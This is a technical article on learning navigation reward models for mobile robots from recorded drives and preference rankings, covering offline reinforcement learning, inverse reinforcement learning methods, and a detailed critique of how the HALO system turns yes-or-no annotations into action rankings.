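# Learning Reward Models for Robot Navigation from Offline Trajectories and Human Preference Rankings

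## What is a navigation reward, and why learn it from recorded drives?

A mobile robot that travels among people, such as a delivery robot on a pavement, chooses a new movement several times a second. Most of the possible movements are poor because they would lead to problems such as hitting a wall or annoying a pedestrian. A navigation reward is a function that scores each movement, with higher scores for better ones, so that a computer can compare them. Engineers usually write these functions by hand, but researchers have more recently started to learn them from recorded drives and people's judgements about alternative movements. The learned function is called a reward model.

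These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act to collect reward. For a robot with one forward-facing camera, the *state* is the current image, which is the information the robot acts on. This state is incomplete because the image doesn't show what is behind the robot. The *action* is a pair of numbers (v, ω), where v is the forward speed in metres per second and ω is the turning rate in radians per second. The pair (0.8, 0) means driving straight ahead at a slow walking pace, and (0.3, 1.0) means turning sharply at low speed. A *policy* is the rule that turns an image into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The *reward* R(s, a) is the number for taking action a in state s.

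One step's reward can be a bad guide. Braking for a pedestrian gains no ground at that moment and pays off only seconds later. Reinforcement learning therefore judges a policy by its *return*, the sum of rewards over the whole drive with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount* γ lies between 0 and 1. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, set it to 0.99 for an indoor robot. A reward 100 steps ahead then counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. For a robot that chooses an action five times a second, 100 steps is 20 seconds of driving.

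### The trouble with writing the reward by hand

The reward in that study is typical of the field. The robot gets a fixed bonus for reaching the goal and a fixed penalty for a collision. On every other step, it gets a small reward proportional to the metres it has gained towards the goal.

Suppose the goal is ten metres ahead and two people stand talking in between. At one metre per second, the robot can pass between them in ten seconds or go round them in twelve, without a collision either way. Rewards for progress depend only on the distance gained towards the goal, so they add up to the same total on both routes before discounting, and the two drives differ only in timing. At five decisions a second and γ = 0.99, the goal bonus keeps about 61 per cent of its value on the direct route and 55 per cent on the detour, so the direct route scores higher even though it cuts through the conversation.

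A designer can add terms. Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, a system that learns a reward model from yes-or-no answers about camera images, wrote a fuller reward by hand as a baseline. Their program simulates each action forward into a short path and adds up four costs:

$$R(v,\omega) = -\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\,d_{\text{goal}} + 1.0\,\theta_{\text{err}} + \tfrac{1}{8}\,c_{\text{obs}} + 1.0\,\lVert a - a_{\text{prev}}\rVert\right)$$

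Here d_goal is the distance from the end of the path to the goal, and θ_err is the error in heading. The obstacle cost c_obs rises steeply as the path nears anything the robot's lidar (a laser range-finder) detects, and the last term penalises abrupt changes of action. The team chose the weights by trying values on its own data. With heading in radians, these weights penalise pointing 57 degrees off course as much as being five metres further from the goal. It is hard to say whether this ratio is right, especially for both a corridor and a plaza.

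A hand-written reward can fail because it lacks a term or because the sensor can't measure a term it has. The formula has no term for crosswalks, for example. When Seneviratne and colleagues tested a conventional lidar-based planner outdoors, it took the direct line to the goal instead of following the sidewalk. The formula does have an obstacle cost, but a laser beam can pass through a glass wall, and the cost then stays low until the robot hits the wall. The same planner collided with glass walls in an indoor hallway.

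The same problem arises on a larger scale with self-driving cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list what a complete driving reward would have to account for: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, passengers' comfort, and effects on everyone outside the car. An outcome the designer leaves out has no effect on the score. They reviewed 19 published papers and judged that 13 used reward shaping, which adds hints about *how* to drive to the reward for the results of driving. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues also found no research on how to measure whether a reward fits the interests of the people it affects. In practice, designers train a policy, watch how it drives and adjust the reward.

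Even a single weight is hard to tune. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes this problem with collision penalties. If the penalty is too low, the learned behaviour is unsafe. But when the penalty was raised sharply in a simulated button-pressing task, a standard method produced policies that avoided all contact and never touched the button.

Language models now do part of this work. A model writes a reward as computer code, a program trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods and shows that the drafts still vary widely in quality. In one round on another simulated button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight rewards that all passed the automatic checks, but the policies trained on them ranged from one that succeeded 89 per cent of the time to one that never did. In the wider comparison,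 some high-scoring policies flailed instead of walking. This is an example of reward hacking, in which behaviour scores highly on the reward but fails to do what people wanted. *EvoNav* (2026) automates reward design for robots in crowds, where simulation takes too much computation for an exhaustive search to be practical. Such automation speeds up trial and error, but every draft still has to be tested with a training run.

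### Recorded drives in place of trial and error

People can often drive considerately even if they couldn't write down a formula for it. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) give this as their reason for collecting demonstrations in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, arguing that showing a robot how to move among people is easier than defining a reward that captures all the competing aims.

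Learning from recordings also means the robot doesn't have to try bad actions to discover that they are bad, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) points out that exploring the real world with an untrained policy is costly or dangerous, and for a robot on a busy pavement it is both. Collisions in a simulator do no damage, but simulated floors, sensors and motors differ from real ones, and policies that work in simulation often fail outside it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys the sources of this problem, known as the reality gap, and the partial remedies. Simulated pedestrians add to the gap because they follow a programmer's model of how people walk.

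The alternative is to learn from offline trajectories, which are recorded drives. Each is a sequence of observations and the actions taken, and learning requires no further driving. But real recordings are expensive to collect and may not match the place where the robot will work, so most research on learning policies this way has used simulated datasets, as *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) notes.

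SCAND is HALO's main dataset. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the SCAND paper, used joysticks to drive two robots around the campus of the University of Texas at Austin: the Spot, a four-legged machine from Boston Dynamics, and the Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle from Clearpath. The driver walked about two metres behind. The recordings cover 138 trajectories, 8.7 hours and 25 miles, indoors and outdoors, at busy times of day and on two football game days. The robots moved at human walking speeds, up to 1.6 metres per second for the Spot and 2.0 for the Jackal. The files contain camera images, lidar scans and the joystick's speed and turning commands, so each moment pairs a state with the action the driver chose. Karnan and colleagues also labelled the social situations along each route, including 34 labels for street crossings and 38 for passing groups in conversation, two situations that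 the hand-written formulas above leave out.

Several features of the dataset limit what anyone can learn from it:

- It contains no rewards. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, counts this among its weaknesses for reinforcement learning. Someone has to supply the numbers afterwards.
- It comes from one American city. Karnan and colleagues warn that it may carry local habits, such as keeping to the right.
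- The recorded action is not the only good one. Karnan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two of the drivers apart on the same route, and ten seconds of driving was enough for it to be right 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The test set was only four trajectories, but the result fits everyday experience: two considerate drivers can handle the same pavement differently.
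- Almost nothing goes wrong. Seneviratne and colleagues describe the demonstrations as "overwhelmingly successful".

The last of these matters most for a reward model. It can't learn to give bad movements low scores without some evidence of what they look like, and careful drivers produce very little.

### What a robot does with a reward, and what it can do without one

A robot needs a program that uses the reward to choose actions. The simplest is a planner, which scores a set of candidate actions at every moment and executes the best. *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) introduced the classic example, the Dynamic Window Approach. It considers only the pairs of speed and turning rate that the robot can reach within a short interval, discards those from which the robot could not stop safely, and picks the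 pair with the best combined score for progress toward the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle. A learned reward can be added to that score as another term. The Dynamic Window Approach needs no training, but it looks only a short way ahead.

The second use is offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset to achieve a high return over the whole drive. Each recorded step needs a reward, and a reward model can supply these for a dataset like SCAND that has none. The usual algorithms then estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

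Actions that nobody recorded are hard to evaluate. If no driver in the data ever swerved towards a hedge at full speed, the network still produces a value for that action, but the value is a guess. A policy that seeks the highest value tends to pick actions whose values have been guessed too high. A robot learning by trial would try the swerve and correct the estimate, but a robot learning from recordings can't. The standard solution is pessimism, which means assuming the worst about actions the data do not cover. In one version, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the penalty shrinks as the data contain more examples of that action in that state. Pessimism protects against gaps in the recordings, but it doesn't help if the reward is wrong about well-recorded actions.

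Three algorithms recur in this field, and they handle unrecorded actions in different ways:

- *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) is the most directly pessimistic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a training term that pushes down the values of actions the policy favours and pushes up those of recorded actions. With a large enough weight on that term, the estimated value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value.
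- *Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), from Kostrikov and colleagues, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It estimates how well the better recorded actions do in each state, then trains a policy to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those of higher value.
- *TD3+BC* takes TD3, an existing algorithm for learning by trial, and adds one term. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to maximise λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where π(s) is the policy's action and a the recorded one. The first part favours high value and the second keeps the policy close to the data.

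The "BC" in that name stands for behaviour cloning, which uses no reward. It trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each state, much as a program is trained to label photographs. This can work well. Karnan and colleagues cloned a policy from SCAND and had 14 people meet the robot indoors, once while standing still and once while walking towards it. On a five-point scale, the participants rated the cloned policy 4.39 for consideration, compared with 2.86 for a standard planner with no social rules.

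Learning a reward has to be justified against behavioural cloning, which is simpler. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyses when offline reinforcement learning does better. If the data come from a perfect expert and nothing more is known about the task, no offline method can improve on cloning by much in the worst case, because the data don't show what to do in situations the expert never met. Offline reinforcement learning gains the advantage when the data are noisy and the task is long. It can also do better on near-expert data when success is signalled only at the end, or when only a few moments demand exactly the right action. Crossing a campus arguably has that last property, because small errors matter at a doorway or a kerb but not along most of the route. But SCAND also looks a good deal like expert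 data, which is the less favourable case for offline reinforcement learning.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues support this. They recorded successful drives in one simulated environment and trained a policy to imitate them by behaviour cloning. It collided in 5 per cent of runs there and in 31 per cent in an environment it had not seen. IQL, trained on the same drives with a hand-written reward, still collided in 27 per cent of runs in the new environment. Adding recorded collisions directly to the IQL data did not help, as the rate was 32 per cent. Collisions fell when the value estimates drew on the recorded failures but the policy copied only the successes.

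## What can recorded drives reveal without any human ranking?

In those experiments, IQL still needed a hand-written reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from the recordings. It assumes that the driver was doing well by some unknown reward and searches for one under which the recorded path scores higher than the other paths the robot could have taken. Such a reward may also be useful in places where nobody has recorded a drive, because a preference for pavement over grass applies on any street that has both, unlike the turns and speeds that a cloned policy copies.

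The classic methods share a procedure:

1. A designer chooses features that describe a path, such as seconds taken or metres driven on grass. Adding up each feature along a path ζ gives its feature counts, f(ζ).
2. The reward of the path is a weighted sum of those counts, θ·f(ζ), with one weight in θ for each feature. A negative weight is a cost.
3. A planner works out which paths do best under the current weights.
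4. The algorithm compares those paths with the driver's, adjusts the weights in the driver's favour, and goes back to step 3.

### Many rewards explain the same drive

The robot described earlier can take a direct route through a conversation in 10 seconds or a detour around it in 12. Suppose it loses one point per second and an unknown c points for cutting through a conversation. The direct route then scores −10 − c and the detour scores −12.

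If the driver takes the detour, any c above 2 explains the choice, from 2.1 to 2,000. If the penalty per second is also unknown, there are even more solutions, including one where both penalties are zero. The detour is still optimal in that case because the two routes tie.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the zero reward, however many drives are recorded. Doubling every reward also leaves the best path unchanged.

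A robot that only imitates an expert may not need to learn the expert's true reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a policy can perform nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. The method matches the robot's average feature counts to the expert's, so both earn the same under every weighted sum of those features, including the true reward. But a robot that uses a learned reward to compare movements the expert never made needs sensible reward values for those movements.

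### Two ways to choose among them

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, rule out the zero reward by requiring the driver's path to win clearly. It must beat every alternative by a margin L(ζ), which grows with the difference between the two paths. For example, L can count the map squares that the alternative visits and the driver did not. Among the weights that satisfy this, the method takes the smallest:

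$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta\cdot f(\zeta_{\text{driver}}) \ge \theta\cdot f(\zeta) + L(\zeta) \ \text{ for every path } \zeta$$

If each second subtracts one point and the margin is 1, the detour must score at least one point more than the direct route, so c must be at least 3. With a margin of 5, c would have to be at least 7.

A real map has too many paths to check one by one, but the algorithm needs to check only the strongest competing path, which an ordinary route planner can find. It then raises the cost of features that appear more on that path than on the driver's, and lowers the cost of those that appear more on the driver's. Because there may be no weights that satisfy the margin exactly, a further term allows violations but penalizes them.

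Ratliff and colleagues tried this on satellite images. Given a single example path along a road, the method learned a map that gave roads a low penalty, and given a single path through the trees, it learned a map that kept the planner under cover. They also trained a classifier to predict the driver's next step directly, a form of behaviour cloning. It typically chose the right step 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but the routes it produced matched the examples poorly.

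Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the margin method struggles when the demonstrations are imperfect. A driver who goes round in eight drives out of ten and cuts through in the other two has no single best path, so no value of c makes both choices clear winners. Their method gives every path a probability instead:

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(\theta)}$$

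Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Many distributions would reproduce the driver's average feature counts. This one has the greatest entropy, so it spreads probability as evenly as possible while matching those counts and adds no preference that isn't needed to match them.

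The algorithm chooses the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f(\zeta)$$

In the example, the driver cut through a conversation in two of ten drives, so the observed count is 0.2 per drive. The expected count is the probability the model assigns to the direct route, 1/(1 + e^(c−2)).

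| Cost c of cutting through | Expected count | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | −0.68 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| 3.39 | 0.20 | 0 |

A negative difference means the model cuts through too often, so the algorithm raises c. It stops when c is about 3.39, where the two counts match.

Now suppose that the driver went round all ten times. The observed count is zero, but the expected count is above zero for every finite c, so the gradient keeps pushing c upwards. In practice, a penalty on large weights or a limit on training time stops it, so the size of c comes from a setting in the algorithm and not from the drives. The margin method has the same weakness, since its answer of 3 or 7 depended on the margin.

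Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on taxi drivers, who are far from consistent. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh and learned weights for 22 features, such as road type and the sharpness of turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route covered 79 per cent of the distance driven, against 75 per cent for the margin method and 72 per cent for choosing the fastest route. The gain was modest, and the fastest route already matched much of what the drivers did.

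### Rough ground and office corridors

The major test of the margin method was on Crusher, a large off-road vehicle. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) extended the method to costs that are not simple weighted sums. Crusher drove more than 600 kilometres using cost maps learned from aerial and satellite data.

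At one test site, drawing example paths took 12 minutes, while classifying the terrain and tuning a cost for each class took an hour. The map learned from the example paths also matched held-back examples better than the hand-tuned map did. In two direct comparisons, Crusher drove slightly farther with the learned map but incurred 23 and 15 per cent less cost. Both comparisons measured cost with the hand-tuned cost function of the vehicle's onboard sensors, which was not used to learn the map.

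The team then replaced that onboard function with a learned one too. Engineers had worked on the original for more than three years, recording 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters. The learned function needed a few hours of human time and about three kilometres of demonstration. Silver and colleagues compared versions over more than 150 kilometres of driving. The best learned version drove about 5 per cent faster than the hand-tuned one, with no statistically significant difference in safety stops.

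Another learned version had twice as many safety stops as the hand-tuned one. Silver and colleagues had trained it with a planner that ignored the limits on how Crusher could turn. Such a planner can go around an obstacle with little added path cost, so a small penalty is enough to reproduce the driver's path. The planner that steered the vehicle had fewer paths to choose from, and the same penalty was too small to make it avoid obstacles reliably. A learned cost that works with one planner can therefore be dangerous with another.

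Pedestrians are harder to model because they react to the robot. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) applies the maximum-entropy idea to the paths of everyone in an encounter at once. The model assigns a probability to each combination of choices, such as who passes on which side, and to the variations in speed and distance within each combination. Since there are infinitely many continuous paths, the algorithm estimates expected feature counts from random samples. The robot finds the most likely joint behaviour and carries out its own part.

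Kretzschmar and colleagues ran this model on a real robot in an office with people in it. People rated its paths as more human-looking than those of other methods. The model can learn from observations of pedestrians or from someone driving the robot by remote control. It assumes that everyone cooperates to let the others through, which is reasonable in an office corridor but not, as they point out, in an evacuation.

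### Rankings that nobody has to make

All these methods take the driver as the standard, so they offer little guidance on how to drive better than the driver did. A ranking of several drives contains more information. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts with ranked demonstrations of varying quality and trains a neural network to give higher total scores to stretches from the better ones. If the scores continue to track quality beyond the best demonstration, a policy trained on them can surpass it. T-REX policies did so in many of the video games and simulated movement tasks on which they were tested.

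T-REX learns from ranked demonstrations, but the ranking doesn't have to come from a person. In one variant, Brown and colleagues recorded a program as it learned a task by trial and error, and assumed that later attempts were better than earlier ones. T-REX needs demonstrations that differ in quality and a ranking that is mostly right. It also works only if the differences between poor and fair attempts indicate what would make an attempt excellent. In a dataset like SCAND, nearly every drive goes well, so there is little difference in quality to rank.

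D-REX, a follow-up from the same group, produces the bad examples itself. It clones a policy from unranked demonstrations, then runs that policy repeatedly while replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks the runs from least to most noisy and trains a reward on that ranking, as in T-REX. This assumes that the clone is better than random behaviour and that more noise makes it worse.

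The assumption is plausible for driving, but collecting the noisy runs brings back either the danger of trial and error on a real pavement or the reality gap of a simulator. Random actions also produce a particular kind of bad driving, jerky and aimless. A network could rank all the runs correctly just by penalising jerkiness, and its reward would then not penalise a robot for gliding smoothly between two people in conversation.

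### Adding paths that nobody drove

Another way to get bad examples is to draw them. *CRESTE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025), a system for navigating cities without a detailed map, adds counterfactual trajectories to inverse reinforcement learning. These are paths the robot could have taken from a recorded moment but did not. A person still has to mark which of the drawn paths are unacceptable, but does not have to rank them.

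The robot is a wheeled Jackal with a camera and a lidar. One network turns their data into a bird's-eye view of the surroundings, and a second, much smaller network gives each spot in that view a reward. Training the second network takes three stages:

1. It learns from three hours of expert driving alone.
2. The program plans paths with this first reward and looks for moments where they depart from the expert's. For these moments it generates ten alternatives by bending the expert's path to either side, and a person marks the bad ones. One to five marks per moment are enough to help.
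3. The network learns again from both the expert's paths and the marked ones. The team can repeat the second and third stages.

In the last stage, training looks for the reward r that maximises

$$J^E(r) - \left[\alpha J^S(r) + (1-\alpha) J^\pi(r)\right]$$

where J^E is the return of the expert's paths, J^S that of the marked bad paths and J^π that of the robot's current policy. Meanwhile, the policy improves to earn as much of this reward as it can. At α = 0, the formula is Abbeel and Ng's kind of imitation, and at α = 1 it only compares good paths with bad ones. Zhang and colleagues used 0.5.

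They measured how often an operator had to take over, for instance because the robot was leaving the sidewalk. Removing the counterfactual paths from training, with everything else unchanged, gave these rates:

| Test site | In the training data? | Takeovers per 100 m without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock North | Yes | 9.20 | 4.60 |
| Woolridge Square | Yes | 6.12 | 0 |
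| Sherlock South | No | 2.41 | 0.86 |
| Trader Joe's | No | 10.49 | 3.73 |
| Hemphill Park | No | 8.57 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that takeovers fell by 69 per cent at unfamiliar sites, but the average rates in their table fall by 79 per cent. The robot drove each route of about 100 metres only twice, so a single takeover changes a rate by about 0.5, which is too little to explain the drop at any of the five sites.

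On a longer urban route, CRESTE drove 1,919 metres with one takeover. The best competing system, which combines learned terrain preferences with obstacle avoidance, drove 1,345 metres with 48 takeovers before time ran out. This comparison is weaker evidence about counterfactual paths, because the two systems also perceive the street differently. CRESTE uses only current observations, and Zhang and colleagues list negotiating paths with pedestrians among its limitations.

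### What successful drives leave out

Ten drives round the conversation show that c is more than 2 but set no upper limit. While the detour is open, this hardly matters because every value above 2 leads to the same choice. But suppose a van blocks the detour for 30 seconds. Waiting and then going round carries a penalty of 42 points, and cutting through carries one of 10 + c. The robot interrupts the conversation if c = 3 but waits if c = 50, and the recorded drives fit both values equally well.

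More varied drives narrow the range of reward functions that fit them. A driver who crosses rough ground to avoid a ditch shows that the ditch is worse. Silver and colleagues estimate that Crusher's three kilometres of demonstration contained millions of examples of places the driver avoided. But avoidance alone doesn't distinguish a boulder from a harmless patch of grass, since the driver goes somewhere else in both cases. Careful drivers also seldom get into situations where every option is bad, so the recordings contain few comparisons between bad options.

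Recorded failures help fill the gap. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016) extends a maximum-entropy method to learn from failed demonstrations as well as successful ones. On simulated and real-robot data, the extended method learned faster and generalised better, especially when successful demonstrations were scarce. Staging failures among pedestrians would be unsafe, and CRESTE avoids the need by using drawn paths marked as acceptable or unacceptable. These marks don't record whether a path clips a kerb or hits a person. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding preferences so that the reward can differ between two poor paths. Those preferences have to come from outside the recordings because standard navigation datasets hold only one executed path for each observation, as Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) note in *CHOP*.

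## How do yes-or-no answers become a ranking of candidate actions?

For each recorded camera image, HALO lists 25 movements the robot could have made and ranks them from best to worst. It calculates the ranking from what the operator did at that moment and a person's answers to a few yes-or-no questions about the image, so nobody has to compare the movements with one another.

### The images and the questions

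Seneviratne and colleagues annotated 25 of the SCAND recordings by hand, about 107,000 images, or *frames*. The front camera on the SCAND robots took 20 frames a second, according to Karnan and colleagues, and an average recording lasts just under four minutes. Twenty-five average recordings would hold about 113,000 frames, so the HALO team seems to have kept nearly all of them. A robot moving at 1.6 metres per second travels only eight centimetres between frames, so neighbouring images are almost identical.

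The team also recorded 116 new scenes with a legged robot, which added about 33,000 frames. Around 100 of these scenes are short drives that stop just before a collision or other unsafe outcome, included to balance the successful driving in SCAND.

For each frame, an annotator sees the image and the operator's action and answers five questions:

1. Can the robot turn left?
2. Can it turn right?
3. Can it slow down?
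4. Can it speed up?
5. Is it in immediate danger or behaving suboptimally?

The first four questions are about what is possible, but HALO uses the answers as preferences. If the robot can turn left and can't turn right, HALO treats left as the preferred direction. This is reasonable when something blocks the right-hand side, but less so when the robot has no reason to turn at all.

The fifth question combines two problems. A robot heading for a wall should slow down or turn, while a robot moving too slowly in an empty corridor should speed up. A "yes" leads to the same kind of correction in both cases, typically a lower speed and a sharp turn.

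Annotators could keep their previous answers as they advanced through the recording, until something relevant changed, such as a pedestrian coming into view. That makes sense for near-identical images, but it means that the 140,000 labelled frames contain far fewer than 140,000 separate judgements. If the answers changed every five seconds on average, the SCAND frames would contain about 1,070 sets of answers. Seneviratne and colleagues do not report the real number, how many annotators took part or how often two annotators would agree.

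### Scoring the actions

The program starts from a reference action (v\*, ω\*), normally the operator's recorded speed and turning rate. If the annotator answered "yes" to the fifth question, a corrective action replaces it. The program then combines five speeds with five turning rates around the reference to form a grid of 25 candidate actions.

Each candidate gets a score from a *Boltzmann distribution*, a formula from physics in which probability falls exponentially as energy rises. Here, distance from the reference action plays the part of energy. For the turning rate, the formula is

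$$P(\omega) = \frac{e^{-|\omega-\omega^*|/\tau_\omega}}{\sum_{\omega'} e^{-|\omega'-\omega^*|/\tau_\omega}}$$

τ is called the temperature. When it is low, the probability drops steeply with distance from the reference, and when it is high, all five turning rates get similar probabilities. A formula of the same form gives the probability of each speed, and an action's score is its turning-rate probability multiplied by its speed probability.

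The annotator's answers affect the ranking through the temperatures. When the answers favour one direction, Seneviratne and colleagues set the temperature so that that direction gets at least 95 per cent of the probability. When there is no preference, they raise the temperature to flatten the distribution. They do not publish the temperatures, so the values in the following example are invented.

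Suppose the operator is driving straight ahead and a pedestrian is standing to the right. The annotator answers that the robot can turn left but not right. The temperature is 0.6 for left turns, which have positive turning rates, and 0.1 for right turns.

| Turning rate (rad/s) | Distance ÷ temperature | Probability | Rank | Probability if both temperatures are 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (hard left) | 1.0 | 18.2% | 3 | 12.5% |
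| 0.3 (slight left) | 0.5 | 29.9% | 2 | 20.6% |
| 0 (reference) | 0 | 49.3% | 1 | 33.9% |
| −0.3 (slight right) | 3.0 | 2.5% | 4 | 20.6% |
| −0.6 (hard right) | 6.0 | 0.1% | 5 | 12.5% |

With equal temperatures, each left turn ties with the matching right turn, and the ranking depends only on each action's distance from the operator's action. The yes-or-no answers break the ties and move the hard left turn above the slight right turn.

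The Plackett-Luce loss, which trains the reward model on these rankings, needs a strict order, so ties have to be broken. If a sorting program broke them by position in the list, it would rank every right turn above the matching left turn, or the reverse, in every frame without a preference. The model would learn this order as if people had chosen it.

Speed works in the same way. Multiplying the two probabilities has the same effect on the order as adding two costs, so the program in effect sorts the actions by

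$$\frac{|v-v^*|}{\tau_v} + \frac{|\omega-\omega^*|}{\tau_\omega}$$

with the lowest total first. Suppose the operator in the example is driving at 0.8 metres per second, and the annotator adds that the robot can slow down but not speed up. With invented temperatures of 0.5 for slower speeds and 0.05 for faster ones, the 25 actions rank as follows:

| Speed (m/s) | Hard right | Slight right | Straight | Slight left | Hard left |
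|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 11 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 10 | **1** | 3 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 23 | 19 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 25 | 24 | 20 | 21 | 22 |

The nine actions that fit all four answers rank highest, and speeding up while turning hard towards the pedestrian ranks last. The ranking contains much more information about bad movements than the recording does.

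### Gaps in the published method

The example uses separate temperatures for left and right, but the published formula has only one temperature for turning. With a single temperature, left and right always tie. Each side also gets less than 40 per cent of the probability, however high the temperature, so the left turns can't reach 95 per cent.

Separate temperatures break the tie, but they don't get the left turns to 95 per cent either. The reference always has the largest single probability, so the two left turns together stay below two-thirds. The 95 per cent target can be met only if the reference counts as part of the preferred side. In the example, the reference and the left turns have a combined probability of 97.4 per cent.

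Even then, the 95 per cent rule doesn't determine the order:

- With temperatures of 0.15 for left and 0.1 for right, the reference and the left turns hold 95.7 per cent. But the slight right turn now ranks above the hard left turn, even though the annotator ruled out turning right. The hard left turn is twice as far from the reference, so it comes out ahead only if the left temperature is more than twice the right one.
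- With a temperature of 0.1 on both sides, the reference and the left turns hold 95.3 per cent. So do the reference and the right turns, and the annotator's answers have no effect on the order.

The method is also consistent if the program moves the centre of the distribution towards the preferred side and then puts the reference first. The abstract's description of the distribution as centred on "the preferred action" could mean this. In the example, moving the centre to 0.3 gives the same order as the temperatures of 0.6 and 0.1.

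A second gap concerns a factor λ, by which the program multiplies every score in a frame. It is meant to express how desirable the scene is. If n is the number of "yes" answers to the first four questions, then

$$\lambda = \begin{cases} 1+n & \text{if the annotator sees no danger} \\ -\dfrac{1}{1+n} & \text{if the annotator flags danger} \end{cases}$$

In an ordinary frame, λ lies between 1 and 5, so multiplying all 25 scores by it leaves their order unchanged. In a danger frame, λ is negative and reverses the order. For example, if the 0 in the first table were a corrective action and n were 2, λ would be −1/3. The correction would then score −0.164, the lowest of the five, and the hard right turn would score −0.0004, the highest.

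That can't be the intended result, because Seneviratne and colleagues state that the reference action always ranks highest. If only the reference moved back to the top, the hard right turn would come second and the slight left turn last, even though the slight left turn is the closest permitted alternative to the correction. Most plausibly, the program ranks danger frames by their probabilities, before λ changes the sign.

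On that reading, λ has no effect on any ranking. It could still affect training through a secondary loss term that fits the size of each reward to a target value. If the targets are the scores after multiplication by λ, this term works against the ranking in danger frames, because it gives the correction the lowest target.

The other descriptions of HALO do not settle these questions. In the conference proceedings abstract, Seneviratne and colleagues describe the candidates as "randomly sampled" around the expert's action. On the research group's page, they describe them as uniformly sampled around a reference action, which fits the regular grid in the full paper. Random candidates would rarely tie, so the sampling method affects the labels. The team promised to release its code and annotations, which would show what the program does, but neither page links to them. The separate temperatures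 and the treatment of danger frames described here are therefore reconstructions.

### How much of the ranking comes from people?

The later CHOP paper describes HALO as learning from "human-ranked actions", which overstates how much of the ranking comes from people. Once the reference action, the grid and the temperature settings are fixed, four yes-or-no answers can select at most 16 of the roughly 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible orderings of 25 actions.

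The temperatures determine the rest of the ranking. In the second table, slowing down slightly ranks above turning slightly left because the example used a temperature of 0.5 for slower speeds. A value of 0.3 would swap the two. HALO's annotators never judged whether it is better to brake for a pedestrian or steer around one, though a navigation reward should capture this kind of judgement.

The method also can't express a preference that depends on speed and turning together. The radius of a robot's path is its speed divided by its turning rate, so a turning rate of 0.6 radians per second gives a radius of 0.67 metres at 0.4 metres per second and 2 metres at 1.2 metres per second. The robot might pass through a doorway at the lower speed but hit the wall beside it at the higher one. But the program scores speed and turning rate separately, so it ranks turning rates in the same order at every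 speed.

In ordinary frames, the ranking is largely a soft form of imitation. The operator's action comes first whatever the annotator answers, and similar actions tend to follow. The answers also stay the same over many frames while the joystick command can change in each one, so much of the variation in the labels comes from the operator. Ordinary behaviour cloning penalises equal deviations to the left and right equally, whereas HALO's ranking can penalise a turn towards a wall more than a turn towards open space. Training the same model on rankings based on distance alone would show how much this adds, but Seneviratne and colleagues report no such comparison.

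Earlier researchers also built rankings without asking people to compare every option. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) automatically ranked clips of a demonstrator playing a video game above clips of the learning program's first attempts. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) also ranked D-REX's noisy runs automatically. Such rankings are fairly reliable when the options differ greatly, as a competent player and a beginner do.

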